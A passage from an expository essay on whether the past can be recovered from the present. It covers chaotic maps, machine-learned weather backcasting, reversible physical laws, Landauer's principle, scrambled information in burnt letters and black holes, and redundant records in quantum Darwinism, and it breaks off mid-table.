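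The first digit of $x$ shows whether the point is in the left or right half of the square. The first digit of $y$ shows which half it was in one step ago, the second digit two steps ago, and so on. An investigator who measures $y$ to ten binary digits, or about one part in a thousand, can therefore say which half the point was in at each of the last ten steps, but has no information about the eleventh. Each further step into the past requires one more bit of $y$, and each further step into the future requires one more bit of $x$, so the horizon formula holds in both directions, with $\lambda=\ln 2$ per step.

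Suppose each step took a day. The best atomic clocks, among the most precise instruments in existence, are accurate to about 18 decimal digits, or 60 bits. An investigator who measured the point that precisely could follow it back for two months. Following it back for a thousand years would take about 365,000 bits. The information survives in full, but no instrument could collect it. For a system like this, Heninger and Johnson's argument applies to the past as well as the future.

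### When several pasts lead to the same present

Other chaotic systems lose the past even for someone who measures the present perfectly. The logistic map, which began as a simple model of population growth, turns a number $x$ between 0 and 1 into $4x(1-x)$. Since $x$ and $1-x$ give the same result, almost every value has two possible predecessors:

$$x_{n-1}=\tfrac12\pm\sqrt{\tfrac14-\tfrac{x_n}{4}}$$

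*Retrodicting Chaotic Systems* (Dingle, Hamzi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that starts at 0.35 and goes to 0.91, then 0.3276, then 0.88111296. An investigator who knows the rule and the exact final value can work backwards, but the number of possible earlier values doubles with each step back.

| Time | Values that fit |
|---|---|
| After 3 steps | 0.8811 |
| After 2 steps | 0.3276, 0.6724 |
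| After 1 step | 0.0900, 0.2138, 0.7862, 0.9100 |
| Start | 0.0230, 0.0567, 0.2688, 0.3500, 0.6500, 0.7312, 0.9433, 0.9770 |

If the eight candidates are equally likely, three bits of information are missing. After 15 steps there would be 32,768 candidates, and after 40 steps, more than a trillion. Waiting for more data doesn't help, because all eight starting values in the table lead to exactly the same future.

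Dingle and colleagues try to do better by ranking the candidates from simplest to most complex. They measure a number's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. There are too few short programs to cover an exponentially growing list, so after $n$ steps a typical candidate takes about $n$ bits to describe. The complexity of the true starting value doesn't depend on the number of steps. If it takes $K$ bits to describe, fewer than about $2^K$ candidates can be simpler, which is a shrinking share of the $2^n$ on the list. With $K=10$, for example, the true value is among roughly the thousand simplest candidates, even when the list has grown to a trillion.

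No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so Dingle and colleagues estimated it with ordinary file-compression software. They tested starting values with one or two decimal places, for up to 15 steps. On the logistic map the true value ranked close to the top, but they admit that the reason is "somewhat trivial": nearly all the other candidates are irrational numbers, whose endless digits the software can't compress. In the example above, 0.35 and 0.65 are the only candidates whose decimals end.

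A harder test is the tent map, which turns $x$ into $2x$ if $x$ is at most 0.5, and into $2-2x$ otherwise. Many of the wrong candidates also have short decimals. After seven steps from 0.68, the true value ranked seventh out of 128. The six ahead of it were 0.07, 0.18, 0.32, 0.43, 0.57 and 0.82, which also have two decimal places. The ranking still recovered more than half of the seven missing bits. Starting values with more decimal places needed more steps before the method gave any advantage.

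Dingle and colleagues also looked for the true value where the candidates are sparsest, reasoning that a simple number should be an outlier. This worked well on a map of complex numbers after more than five steps. It saved only a few bits on the logistic map and none on the tent map, where the candidates are spread evenly.

Ranking by simplicity works because someone chose a round number as the starting value. Knowing this is a form of prior knowledge, like knowing that a damaged word is English. Dingle and colleagues point out that no method could identify a starting value picked at random from the candidates. Almost all real numbers have endless random digits, so such a value would be no simpler than its rivals. There is no reason to expect the position of an air molecule to be a round number.

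The method also fails if the investigator measures the final value imprecisely. Rounding 0.88111296 to 0.88 turns the candidate 0.35 into 0.350204…, which no longer looks simple. The rounding changes the final value by 0.0011 but moves the candidate by only 0.0002, because errors usually shrink going backwards along any one branch of the logistic map. The investigator therefore still knows each candidate's value precisely and is unsure only about which one is right.

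### Why order can hide the past as well as chaos

Retrodiction fails because states that were once far apart come close together or merge, whereas forecasts fail because small differences grow. The baker's map squeezes the square vertically, halving differences in height at every step. The logistic map folds the interval from 0 to 1 in half, so that two separate values land on the same point. Chaotic systems that stay within bounds have to squeeze or fold as well as stretch, because stretching alone would carry states out of bounds. Orderly systems can also squeeze, and many squeeze without stretching or folding.

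Replacing the 4 in the logistic map's formula with 2.5 makes the map orderly instead of chaotic. Almost every starting value then leads towards 0.6, and the difference from 0.6 eventually halves at every step. Each step further into the past still requires about one more bit of precision, as in the baker's map.

Rupprecht and Vural tested how well one can retrodict the logistic map for different values of $r$. They divided the interval into 500 small bins at random places, followed 10,000 starting points from each bin for up to 500 steps, and calculated how uncertain the starting bin remains for someone who sees only the final bin. Here is the pattern they found for a few values of $r$.

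| $r$ | Behaviour after many steps | Bits learned about the start |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | Settles on one value | 0 |
| 3.2 | Alternates between two values | about 1 |
| 3.5 | Cycles through four values | about 2 |
| about 3.57 | Onset of chaos | the most, limited by the size of the bins |
| 3.65 | Chaotic, alternating between two separate ranges | about 1 |
| 4 | Chaotic across the whole interval | almost 0 |

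When the system settles on one value, its final state is the same wherever it started. When it alternates between two values, the starting value determines which of them appears on even-numbered steps, so an investigator who has counted the steps can rule out roughly half of the possible starting values. Each doubling of the cycle adds about one more bit of information. The doublings come faster until chaos begins at about 3.57, which is why retrodiction works best there. Beyond that point the separate ranges merge again, and by 3.68 the mixing is complete. Retrodiction improves again in islands of order within the chaotic region, such as a cycle of three values near 3.83.

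With $r=4$, the final bin still rules out most starting values, so it gives as many bits about the exact start as it ever did. But the values that remain form thin slivers scattered through all 500 starting bins, so the investigator can't tell which bin the system started in, or even which half of the interval.

### Running the weather backwards

Friction and heat flow shrink differences in the atmosphere very strongly, especially at small scales. A model of convection that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 shows how this makes retrodiction harder. The model has three variables, and its Lyapunov exponents are 0.91, 0 and −14.57. Running the equations backwards reverses the signs, so the largest exponent becomes 14.57 and errors grow 16 times as fast as they do forwards. Measuring the present ten times more precisely extends a forecast by 2.5 units of time, but a calculation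 into the past by only 0.16.

In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore expected that retrodicting the weather by such calculations would be practically impossible. They instead used 40 years of global weather data to train one neural network to predict the weather a day ahead and an identical one to infer the weather a day earlier. To cover more than one day, each network takes its own output as its next input.

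A result counted as skilful if its departures from the seasonal average correlated with the real ones at 0.6 or higher. For the pressure pattern about five kilometres up, the forecasts stayed skilful for 9.1 days and the "backcasts" for 6.5. In a simulated atmosphere, the past was even harder to infer relative to the future.

A backcast can work because the network learns which large-scale weather patterns usually come before which others, rather than running the equations backwards. It never has to deal with states that don't occur in the atmosphere. Its data also leave out the small, fast motions in which errors would explode. Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this explanation on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks given only the slow variables at widely spaced times produced good forecasts and usable backcasts. When the networks were given all the variables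 at the finest time step, their backcasts blew up and their forecasts of the slow variables became about seven times worse.

An ideal reasoner could not do worse with more data, because it could always ignore the extra. The result therefore applies to these networks and is not a limit for a superintelligence. By Rupprecht and Vural's equation, a system's present state contains as much information about its past as about its future whenever its statistics stay the same over time. The weather's statistics roughly do, apart from the seasons and slow changes in climate, so today's weather should contain about as much information about last week as about next week. There can still be a gap between 6.5 and 9.1 days, because equal amounts of information can leave errors of different sizes, and the networks may also extract the information less well in one direction. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute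 the gap to irreversible processes such as friction, and it is widest in the tropics, where such processes are strongest.

### Observations along the way

Heninger and Johnson's argument doesn't simply carry over to the past, mainly because many people observed the weather of 1950 as it happened, while nobody can observe next week's weather today. An investigator of the past may have data from many different times, and in a chaotic system even crude data of this kind can be very informative.

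Suppose someone had watched the logistic map run from 0.35 and noted only whether each value was below or above 0.5. The note for the first three values would be "below, above, below". The final value 0.8811 leaves eight possible starts, but only 0.35 fits the note, because each observation halves the number of candidates as fast as the map doubles it. With a longer note, the investigator doesn't need the final value. Twenty such observations typically narrow the start down to about one part in a million, because chaos magnifies tiny differences in the starting value until even a crude instrument can detect them.

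Meteorologists use the same principle in reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by combining old observations with a modern forecasting model. The model starts from an estimate of the atmosphere and predicts the next few hours. Meteorologists compare the prediction with what stations, ships, balloons and satellites recorded, and correct the estimate, giving more weight to more reliable data. The model then starts again from the corrected estimate. Errors have only a few hours to grow before the next correction, so the reconstruction can follow the real weather for decades, even though no forecast could.

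ERA5, the ECMWF reanalysis that supplied the data for Hassanzadeh and colleagues, uses a model with a grid spacing of about 31 kilometres. The Twentieth Century Reanalysis goes back to 1836. Its only weather observations are readings of surface air pressure, from which it infers winds high in the atmosphere that nobody measured. This works because pressure and wind are physically linked. But the method depends on barometer readings taken at the time, and it provides little information about the weather where those readings are scarce.

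Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, took the use of later observations much further. They wanted to know how long a weather forecast could stay accurate if it started from the best possible estimate of the atmosphere. They ran GraphCast, a machine-learned weather model, forward from the ERA5 estimate for a given moment and compared the result with the weather that followed. They then calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error, adjusted all the numbers slightly, and repeated the process many times. They compared only two days of weather at first, then extended the comparison in steps to two weeks.

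Vonich and Hakim did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. After ten days, the average error was 86% lower than in ordinary GraphCast forecasts, and the improvement was at least 77% in every case. The adjusted forecasts remained better until about day 30, well beyond the two weeks of weather used to adjust them. For 61 of the starting times, they extended the comparison to 32 days. These forecasts stayed above the 0.6 threshold for 27.5 days and still had some detectable skill after 33.

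Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments depend on weather that had not happened yet. For retrodiction this is no objection, since the later weather is legitimate evidence about an earlier state. What matters is whether the adjusted starting states were closer to the real atmosphere or only suited GraphCast better. Vonich and Hakim tested this by giving the same states to a different model, Pangu-Weather. After four days, they had reduced GraphCast's error by 62% but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%. (Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, which accounts for some of the difference.)

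The adjustments therefore seem partly to correct errors in the starting states and partly to compensate for GraphCast's own faults. On average they strengthened the circulation of air between the tropics and subtropics, which other evidence suggests is too weak in ERA5, so at least some of them are probably real corrections. But the method can't separate corrections from compensation, and Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that the true starting states remain unknown.

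They also take their results as evidence that the real atmosphere is predictable at large scales for at least 30 days, well beyond the conventional limit. The starting state contains only about 1.6% as many numbers as the month of weather it has to reproduce, so the adjustments could not simply have stored the answer. However, Selz and Craig tested six machine-learned weather models, including GraphCast, and none reproduced the rapid growth of tiny errors in a physically consistent way. If that growth matters as much in the real atmosphere as in physics-based models, a starting state that gives an accurate month-long forecast in GraphCast would not give one in reality, however precisely it was measured.

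## Reversible laws and scrambled information

Suppose someone wrote a letter answering yes or no to a marriage proposal, then burned it before anyone else saw it. The first premise of the argument for recovering the past is that physical laws destroy no information. If this is true, the ash, smoke, heat and light from a "yes" letter must differ in some way from those of a "no" letter, and remain different forever.

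The logistic map is not reversible, since it turns 0.35 and 0.65 into the same number. The premise is that the fundamental laws of physics never turn two different states into the same state.

### Why different pasts lead to different presents

In classical physics, the state of a system consists of the position $q$ and momentum $p$ of every particle. It is a point in phase space, which has one axis for each of these numbers. If someone knows the state only roughly, the possible states fill a region of phase space. By Liouville's theorem, the volume of this region stays constant as the system evolves, although its shape may change greatly.

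The theorem follows from Hamilton's equations, which describe the motion in terms of the total energy $H$:

$$\frac{dq}{dt}=\frac{\partial H}{\partial p},\qquad \frac{dp}{dt}=-\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}$$

For each pair of coordinates, the rate at which the region expands is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial q}\left(\frac{\partial H}{\partial p}\right)+\frac{\partial}{\partial p}\left(-\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}\right)=0$$

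If a range of possible states spreads out in position, it narrows equally in momentum. One can also solve the equations backwards from any state, so two different states never merge. Someone who knows the laws therefore keeps the same amount of uncertainty whether they calculate forwards or backwards.

The baker's map preserves area in the same way. But in Lorenz's weather model, regions of possible states shrink quickly, because its three Lyapunov exponents add up to −13.66. The model includes friction but leaves out the molecules that friction warms. A description that included every molecule would lose no information.

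Quantum mechanics has a similar rule, called unitarity. The overlap $\langle\phi|\psi\rangle$ between two quantum states measures how hard they are to tell apart. When it is zero, some measurement can distinguish them with certainty. If $U$ is the operation that carries every state from the past to the present, the laws guarantee that $U^\dagger U=1$, and so

$$\langle U\phi|U\psi\rangle=\langle\phi|U^\dagger U|\psi\rangle=\langle\phi|\psi\rangle$$

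Anyone can tell the "yes" and "no" letters apart by reading them, so the letters have no overlap. Their remains therefore have no overlap either. Some measurement would still distinguish the remains with certainty, though it might have to involve every particle and all the light from the fire at once.

Some versions of quantum mechanics are an exception, because they hold that quantum states sometimes collapse at random into one of several alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thermodynamic Asymmetry in Time* points out that these theories contain collapses but no "uncollapses". If one of them is correct, nature does erase information, and the first premise is false as it stands. The rest of the argument assumes that these theories are wrong, which is the assumption most favourable to the optimists.

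### How entropy rises when nothing is lost

A fire increases entropy, and this may seem to contradict Liouville's theorem. The entropy that rises belongs to a coarse-grained description, which covers a few large-scale quantities, such as temperature and pressure, and ignores microscopic detail. Ludwig Boltzmann defined the entropy of such a description as

$$S=k\ln|\Gamma_M|$$

where $|\Gamma_M|$ is the volume of phase space that fits the description and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. This volume can grow even though the region of states that the system could really be in does not.

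For example, suppose some particles bounce between the walls of a box one metre wide without touching each other. They all start in the left half, moving at up to one metre per second in either direction. After 100 seconds they have spread through the whole box. But at any given place, the possible velocities fall in bands one centimetre per second wide, separated by gaps of the same width. A particle with a velocity in one of the gaps would have had to start in the right half.

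An investigator who measures velocities to the nearest millimetre per second can see the bands and work out that every particle started on the left. Someone who measures to the nearest ten centimetres per second sees an evenly filled box, so for them the entropy has risen by one bit per particle. The bands keep getting thinner, and after 10,000 seconds the first investigator can't see them either.

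*On burning a lump of coal* (Alonso-Serrano and Visser, 2015) applies the same entropy accounting to fire. The entropy of the coarse description equals the original entropy plus the information in the correlations that the description ignores. For light from an ideal glowing body, this hidden information averages 3.9 bits per photon, with a standard deviation of 2.5 bits.

A five-gram sheet of paper releases about 75,000 joules when it burns. If a fifth of this energy leaves as radiation at 1,200 kelvin, the fire emits about $3\times10^{23}$ photons, which carry about $10^{24}$ bits of entropy. The text of a one-page letter contains a few thousand bits. The spectrum of the light from a burning letter shows the temperature of the flame, but it looks the same whatever the letter said.

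Hidden information can sometimes be recovered. In a spin echo experiment, atomic nuclei in a magnetic field start out aligned and produce a radio signal. They rotate at slightly different rates, so they fan out and the signal disappears. A well-timed pulse then puts the fastest nuclei behind the slowest. As the fastest catch up, the nuclei realign and the signal returns.

This works because the experimenters know how the nuclei fell out of step and can reverse it with one pulse. Ahmadi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Irreversibility from Inaccessible Endogenous Quantum Histories*, simulated what happens to hidden information without such a reversal. When the particles interacted in a complicated way, the hidden information kept influencing the system, but its effects occurred at many different frequencies and did not restore the original order during the period studied. When Ahmadi changed the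 dynamics so that many of the frequencies coincided, the system, starting from the same state, returned to low entropy. The information survives in both cases, so whether order returns depends on how the dynamics organise it, and nobody has arranged the dynamics of a fireplace to restore the letters burned in it.

### What erasing a bit costs

A computer can set a memory cell to zero whatever it held before. The fundamental laws forbid two different physical states from merging into one, so the difference between the cell's possible earlier values must pass into its surroundings. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing the cell must therefore release a minimum amount of heat.

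Bennett, in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, explains the reasoning. Before the erasure, the cell could be in either of two states, and afterwards it can be in only one. Since the total entropy of the microscopic state cannot fall, the rest of the computer and its surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the cell loses, which is $k\ln2$ for a random bit. If the entropy leaves as heat at temperature $T$, the heat is at least

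$$Q=kT\ln 2$$

Landauer's principle sets a minimum on the heat released by erasing information. At room temperature the minimum is about $3\times10^{-21}$ joules per bit, or about $10^{-17}$ joules for a letter of 3,000 bits. In *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025) note that practical erasure releases far more.

*Information Is Not Physical* (2026) argues that Landauer's principle establishes only the minimum heat released when two possibilities are reduced to one. It does not prove that erasure destroys information by turning it into heat. The reversible laws behind the principle imply that the difference between a 0 and a 1 moves into the surroundings. But the principle gives no method for recovering that difference, and measuring the amount of heat doesn't help, because the minimum is the same for both, much as a blank sheet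 of paper gives off practically the same heat when burned as a letter does.

The minimum also does not apply to every deletion. If a computer holds two copies of a file that are known to be identical, it can subtract one from the other, leaving zeros in place of the second. The step is reversible, because adding the remaining copy to the zeros restores the deleted one, so in principle it need not give off any heat.

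### Reading the burnt letter

In *The ultimate physical limits of privacy*, Aaronson considers whether burning a piece of paper keeps its contents secret for ever. He writes that no technology we could seriously envision would recover the text. But because the microscopic laws of physics are reversible, he thinks we cannot rule out that a civilisation in the very far future might recover it. Such a civilisation might even reconstruct past states of the writer's brain, including thoughts the writer never put on paper.

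In the discussion below the post, a reader objected that nobody needs to unburn the paper physically, since measuring the remains and simulating the fire would be enough. Aaronson agreed, but replied that measuring the remains accurately enough would in practice amount to complete control over the whole region. Anyone who knew the final state completely could run the equations backwards.

Aaronson gives a counting argument for the case where someone knows only part of the final state. Suppose an investigator is uncertain about $N$ bits of the past, some process mixes them thoroughly, and the investigator then learns $M$ bits about the result. Each new bit halves the number of possible pasts, but the investigator knows almost nothing about any particular bit of the past until $M$ is very close to $N$.

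Suppose the process replaces 100 unknown bits with 100 random combinations of them. Each combination records whether the sum of a random selection of the original bits, typically about half of them, is odd or even. If the mixing is reversible, none of the combinations is redundant, so all 100 together determine the original bits exactly. The table shows what someone would know about the original bits after learning fewer than 100 combinations.

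| Combinations learned | Pasts that still fit | Chance that a chosen bit is settled |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | about $10^{15}$ | about $10^{-15}$ |
| 90 | 1,024 | 0.001 |
| 95 | 32 | 0.03 |
| 99 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |

After 90 combinations, the investigator has cut the number of possible pasts from about $10^{30}$ to about a thousand. This settles a chosen bit if some of the combinations can be added together so that every other bit cancels. The $2^{90}$ ways to choose which combinations to add give $2^{90}$ different selections of the original bits, out of $2^{100}$ possible selections. The chance that one of them is the chosen bit on its own is therefore about $2^{-10}$, or 0.001. If none of them is, exactly half of the remaining pasts have a 0 in that place and half have a 1.

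The investigator has 90 bits of information about the past, but nearly all of it concerns how the bits relate to each other rather than the values of individual bits. A superintelligence could solve the equations instantly, but it would find the same 1,024 possible pasts.

### What counts as unknown

$N$ includes everything unknown that took part in the mixing, so for a burnt letter it is far larger than the number of bits in the text. Burning five grams of paper uses at least 20 litres of air, and the positions and velocities of its molecules amount to about $2\times10^{25}$ unknown bits. If the fire mixed the text thoroughly with all of them, an investigator who knew all but a millionth of the information in the remains would still lack $2\times10^{19}$ bits.

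Knowing English reduces the uncertainty about the text by thousands of bits, which is negligible on this scale. Knowing the state of the air would help far more. Hayden and Preskill (2007), in *Black holes as mirrors*, consider an investigator who knows the laws and the initial state of everything except a message of $k$ bits. In a classical system, for almost any way of mixing, the investigator can identify the message by reading $k+c$ bits of the output, with a failure probability of at most $2^{-c}$. For a letter of 3,000 bits, any 3,020 bits of the remains would be enough, with less than one chance in a million of failure. But the investigator would need to have measured every other molecule in the room before the fire, when the letter could still be read directly.

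Real fires do not mix everything thoroughly. Ink can remain visible on charred paper, and someone with such a fragment can read it without any information about the air. Aaronson's argument applies to whatever the fire mixed thoroughly. In simple models, thorough mixing is fast, taking time proportional to $n\log n$, or even $\log n$, for $n$ parts.

### The quantum version

The basic unit of quantum information is the qubit, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Thorough mixing hides information even better in qubits than in ordinary bits. Aaronson, citing Hayden and Preskill, writes that an investigator can learn essentially nothing about any of the original qubits until they have measured about half of all the qubits that were mixed.

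Hayden and Preskill make this precise. If a message of $k$ qubits is mixed into a system of $n$ qubits altogether, it becomes recoverable after about

$$\frac{n+k}{2}$$

qubits have come out. This holds even for an investigator who knows the initial state of everything except the message, for whom a classical system would have given up the message after little more than $k$ bits.

Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, which is one reason an investigator can't restore a quantum message from just any 40 of 100 thoroughly mixed qubits. If that were possible, a second investigator could restore the message from 40 of the remaining 60, and there would be two copies.

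This reason does not apply to a letter, because written text can be copied, but a calculation by the physicist Don Page does. In *Black Hole Information*, he found that the smaller part of a thoroughly mixed quantum system typically contains very little information. By his formula, any 40 of 100 qubits hold less than a millionth of a bit on average, any 50 hold about 0.7 bits, and any 60 hold about 20 bits. A ten-bit message therefore becomes readable at about 55 qubits, which agrees with Hayden and Preskill's formula.

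For the burnt letter, the qubits include those of the ash, smoke, air and light, even any photons that have escaped into space. Someone who does not know the air's initial state needs nearly all of these qubits, as in the classical case.

Black holes are the extreme case. Hayden and Preskill imagine a diary whose owner wants to destroy it, and a forensic scientist who can restore burned pages from their ashes and smoke. The owner therefore drops it into a black hole, which slowly evaporates by giving off radiation. Hayden and Preskill assume that the evaporation is unitary and that the black hole mixes its contents quickly. If the black hole is young, the scientist can't recover the diary's contents until about half of the black hole has evaporated. If it is past that point and he has collected all the earlier radiation, he can recover them almost at once, after the black hole emits slightly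 more qubits than the diary contained.

Hayden and Preskill do not know whether the scientist could decode the information in a reasonable time. The quick return of information also depends on the kind of mixing. *Free fermionic black holes as polarised mirrors* (2026) shows that it does not occur if the particles inside behave as free fermions, which do not interact with each other.

### Why statistics alone gives the wrong past

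Since nobody can measure every molecule, an investigator starts from a coarse description of the present and asks which past is most probable. The obvious method, treating all the microscopic states that fit the description as equally likely, works very well for predicting the future but fails completely for inferring the past.

Suppose a box contains 100 particles, 60 of them now in the left half, and at each step one particle, chosen at random, moves to the other half. Each particle behaves like the bit that flips with probability 0.01, so on average the excess on the left shrinks by 2% per step, and the numbers will approach 50 on each side. But the process looks the same in both directions of time. If every arrangement was equally likely to begin with, the 60 most probably arose by a chance fluctuation from numbers that were closer to equal.

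| Steps ago | Average on the left, with all arrangements equally likely | Average on the left, if all 100 started there 80 steps ago |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 20 | 57 | 65 |
| 40 | 54 | 72 |
| 80 | 52 | 100 |

Both columns fit the present equally well. An investigator who knew which particle moved at each step could calculate the true history, but the number 60 alone does not determine it.

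The same reasoning gives an absurd result when applied to a fireplace. Suppose a charred scrap with the word "yes" on it lies in the ash. Far more of the microscopic states that fit this scene would have arisen from smoke and dust coming together by chance than from a burning letter. By this reasoning, there was probably never a letter, and the reader's memories of it are probably accidents too. *Topics on Foundations of Physics* (2026) calls this a "disastrous retrodiction" and gives the example of someone who remembers that their ice cream used to be more frozen, a past that the statistical argument treats as very unlikely.

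Most physicists and philosophers avoid the result by assuming that the universe started in a state of very low entropy, an assumption the philosopher David Albert named the past hypothesis. In Bayesian terms, it changes the prior so that histories in which order appears by chance lose nearly all their weight. It also explains why records work. The reading on a bathroom scale is a record of someone's weight only if the scale read zero before they stepped on it, and ink is evidence of a writer only if the paper was blank beforehand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Albert and Barry Loewer regard the low-entropy beginning as this kind of starting condition, or "ready state", for the whole world.

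*Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) notes strong cosmological evidence for a low-entropy beginning, including the nearly thermal radiation left over from the early universe. The hot gas had low entropy even though it was near equilibrium. Gravity makes matter clump, so evenly spread matter is very far from its most probable arrangement. In *Quantum Pasts and the Utility of History* (1997), the physicist James Hartle puts the entropy of the matter and radiation in the region now visible at about $10^{80}k$ when the first atoms formed, compared with $10^{120}k$ if all the matter had been in a black hole.

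The cosmological evidence itself consists of records, so it can't convince someone who doubts all records. Rovelli and Wolpert (2024), in *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument*, reply that such a doubter needs the laws of physics to conclude that records are probably accidents. Those laws relate the state of the world at different times, and we know them only from records of past observations. Someone who discards the records therefore loses the laws, and so has no reason left to discard the records. Rovelli and Wolpert acknowledge that this shows only that the standard argument against our records undermines itself, not that the records are reliable.

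Philosophers have other objections to the past hypothesis. John Earman argues that nobody can state it properly in general relativity. Eric Winsberg points out that low entropy in the universe as a whole does not guarantee that entropy rises in each small part of it, such as a fireplace.

A superintelligence would need to assume something like a low-entropy beginning as much as a human historian does, because no amount of analysis can derive this from a coarse description of the present. The assumption makes it reasonable to believe that the ash was once paper and that someone wrote on it, but it is equally compatible with the letter having said "yes" or "no".

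### The present quantum state is not enough

In classical physics, someone who knew the exact present state could do without any assumption about the beginning. Hartle argues that this is not generally true in quantum mechanics. To predict the future, one needs only the present state, meaning the quantum state after taking the present data into account. The probability of a past event also depends on the initial state $\Psi$:

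$$P(\text{past event}\mid\text{present data})=\frac{\lVert P_{\text{data}}\,P_{\text{event}}\,\Psi\rVert^2}{\lVert P_{\text{data}}\,\Psi\rVert^2}$$

Each $P$ on the right is an operation that keeps only the part of the quantum state in which the data or the event occurs.

Suppose, for example, that one electron starts with its spin pointing left and another with its spin pointing right. Someone measures each spin horizontally and is certain to find "left" for the first and "right" for the second. Someone else then measures both spins vertically and happens to find "up" each time, which leaves the two electrons in exactly the same state. Running the equations backwards from "up" gives equal odds that the horizontal result was left or right. Those odds are wrong for both electrons, because anyone who knows an electron's starting spin can infer its horizontal result with certainty.

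This is consistent with unitarity. If there is no collapse, the complete quantum state also contains the alternative in which the vertical measurement came out "down", and the relation between the two alternatives still distinguishes left from right. But an investigator who has seen "up" has access only to that alternative. In the discussion of his post, Aaronson notes that beings who measure someone's quantum data could presumably never undo their own measurement. Only more powerful beings who controlled the first beings' complete quantum state could undo it.

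Hartle adds that total ignorance about the initial state is mathematically equivalent to assuming that the universe began infinitely hot, which contradicts what astronomers see. Almost every inference about the past therefore depends to some degree on a theory of how the universe began.

Some large objects, whose behaviour is close to classical, are exceptions. Astronomers can work out past positions of the planets from their present positions and velocities alone. Hartle explains that this is possible only when friction, chaos, random noise and any dependence on earlier history are all negligible. In a fire, friction and noise alone are far too large.

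## Redundant records and radiation that leaves the Earth

The second premise of the argument for recovering the past is that an investigator can collect enough of the present, and how much is enough depends on how the information is spread. If the writer of the burnt letter had kept a carbon copy, an investigator would need that one sheet instead of nearly all the ash, smoke, air and light. The laws of physics preserve the information either way, but an investigator can easily find an answer that exists in many separate places, and practically cannot recover one spread thinly over everything in the room.

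### How one bit becomes many copies

The physicist Wojciech Zurek coined the term "quantum Darwinism" for the process by which an object's surroundings come to hold many copies of the same information about it. The term alludes to survival of the fittest because only properties that withstand repeated copying are recorded many times in the surroundings.

Strasberg (2026), in *Redundant Records of the Past*, illustrates the process with a small quantum circuit. One qubit is the object and four others, all starting at 0, are its surroundings. Four gates then act, one for each surrounding qubit. Each gate flips its qubit if the object is 1 and does nothing if the object is 0. If the object starts in a combination of 0 and 1, the result is

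$$c_0|0\rangle+c_1|1\rangle\;\to\;c_0|00000\rangle+c_1|11111\rangle$$

Anyone who reads one of the four surrounding qubits now knows whether the object is 0 or 1. If the two values are equally likely, that reading gives one bit of information, and reading the other three adds nothing. Four people who each read a different qubit would agree on the value. In a thoroughly mixed system of 100 qubits, by contrast, someone who reads any 40 learns almost nothing.

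The copies last only if the surroundings do not scramble the information in them. *Quantum Theory of the Classical* (Zurek, 2022) describes a simulation in which one qubit interacts with 16 others, which interact with each other about a hundredth as strongly. At first the copies multiply, until a few of the 16 are enough to identify the central qubit's state. Then the weak interactions gradually spread the information across all 16, until a single one holds almost none of it.

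People learn about their surroundings mostly from light rather than air because photons hardly ever interact with each other, so each small part of the light keeps its own copy of the information about an object. Air molecules also pick up information when they bounce off an object, but they soon collide with each other and scramble it, as Riedel, Zurek and Zwolak (2016) explain in *The Objective past of a quantum universe*.

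The light also has to come from a source brighter than the object. Bennett (2009), in *Quantum Information, the Ambiguity of the Past, and the Birth and Death*, gives the example of a pottery kiln. When everything inside has reached the same temperature, the pots and the walls glow equally, so the pots are invisible. A lamp shining in from outside makes them visible again.

### Records of things that no longer exist

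Retrodiction needs records of an object's earlier states, but definitions of quantum Darwinism usually concern what the surroundings contain about its present state. In an example by Riedel and colleagues, an object has an even chance of ending up as 0 or 1 at each of three moments, and each time three fresh qubits copy the result. If the object was 0, then 1, then 0, the nine qubits read 000111000. Someone with one qubit from each group can work out the whole history, and there are enough qubits for three people to do so separately.

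Strasberg extends the theory to objects that have since changed or disappeared. He points out that a dinosaur bone is evidence that dinosaurs once existed, not that they still do. He adds a final gate to his circuit that resets the object to a standard state, whatever its earlier state. The four surrounding qubits then contain no information about the object's present state, so by the usual definitions the redundancy is gone. But all four still contain information about the object's state before the reset.

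He also simulated a real type of experiment, in which atoms fly one at a time through a box that holds a few microwave photons. Each atom's state changes slightly depending on how many photons are in the box. The photons leak out, and by the end of the simulation, after 4,000 atoms, the box is almost certainly empty. But groups of just eight atoms that passed through early still reliably show whether the box started with two photons or none, and will do so as long as nothing disturbs them.

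Many inaccurate records can be reliable together, like the 13,000 copies of the flipping bit. Suppose each copy of a bit is correct with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and both values were equally likely to begin with. The best guess from $n$ copies is then wrong with probability at most

$$\tfrac12\left(2\sqrt{0.9\times0.1}\right)^n=\tfrac12\times0.6^n$$

With ten copies this is 0.3%, and with thirty it is about one in nine million. The copies' errors must be independent, however. Strasberg gives an example in which each surrounding qubit is very likely to be right, but whenever one is wrong, they all are. Thirty such copies are no more reliable than one, just as thirty newspapers that reprint the same agency report are no more reliable than the report itself.

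Having many copies of a record does not guarantee access to it either. Physicists have calculated that light scattered from a tiny sphere contains an enormous number of copies of the sphere's position. Strasberg notes that these calculations apply to spheres smaller than a virus, and that the information is in tiny phase shifts in the light, which the human eye cannot detect. A superintelligence with better instruments might detect them, so this obstacle depends on technology.

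Other records are accessible but cover only some facts. According to an estimate Strasberg cites, between 16,000 and 80 million *Tyrannosaurus rex* lived for every one whose fossil people have found. Those fossils are ample evidence of what the species looked like, but almost none of the individual animals left a known record.

### Bennett's classes of information

Bennett, in *Entanglement, Decoherence, and the fate of Jimmy Hoffa*, sorts information about the past by how widely it has spread.

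| Class | Example | What an investigator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Never recorded | Which of two routes a particle took through an interferometer | Nothing |
| Known to few | A secret that its keepers can deny | Find a keeper or a surviving trace |
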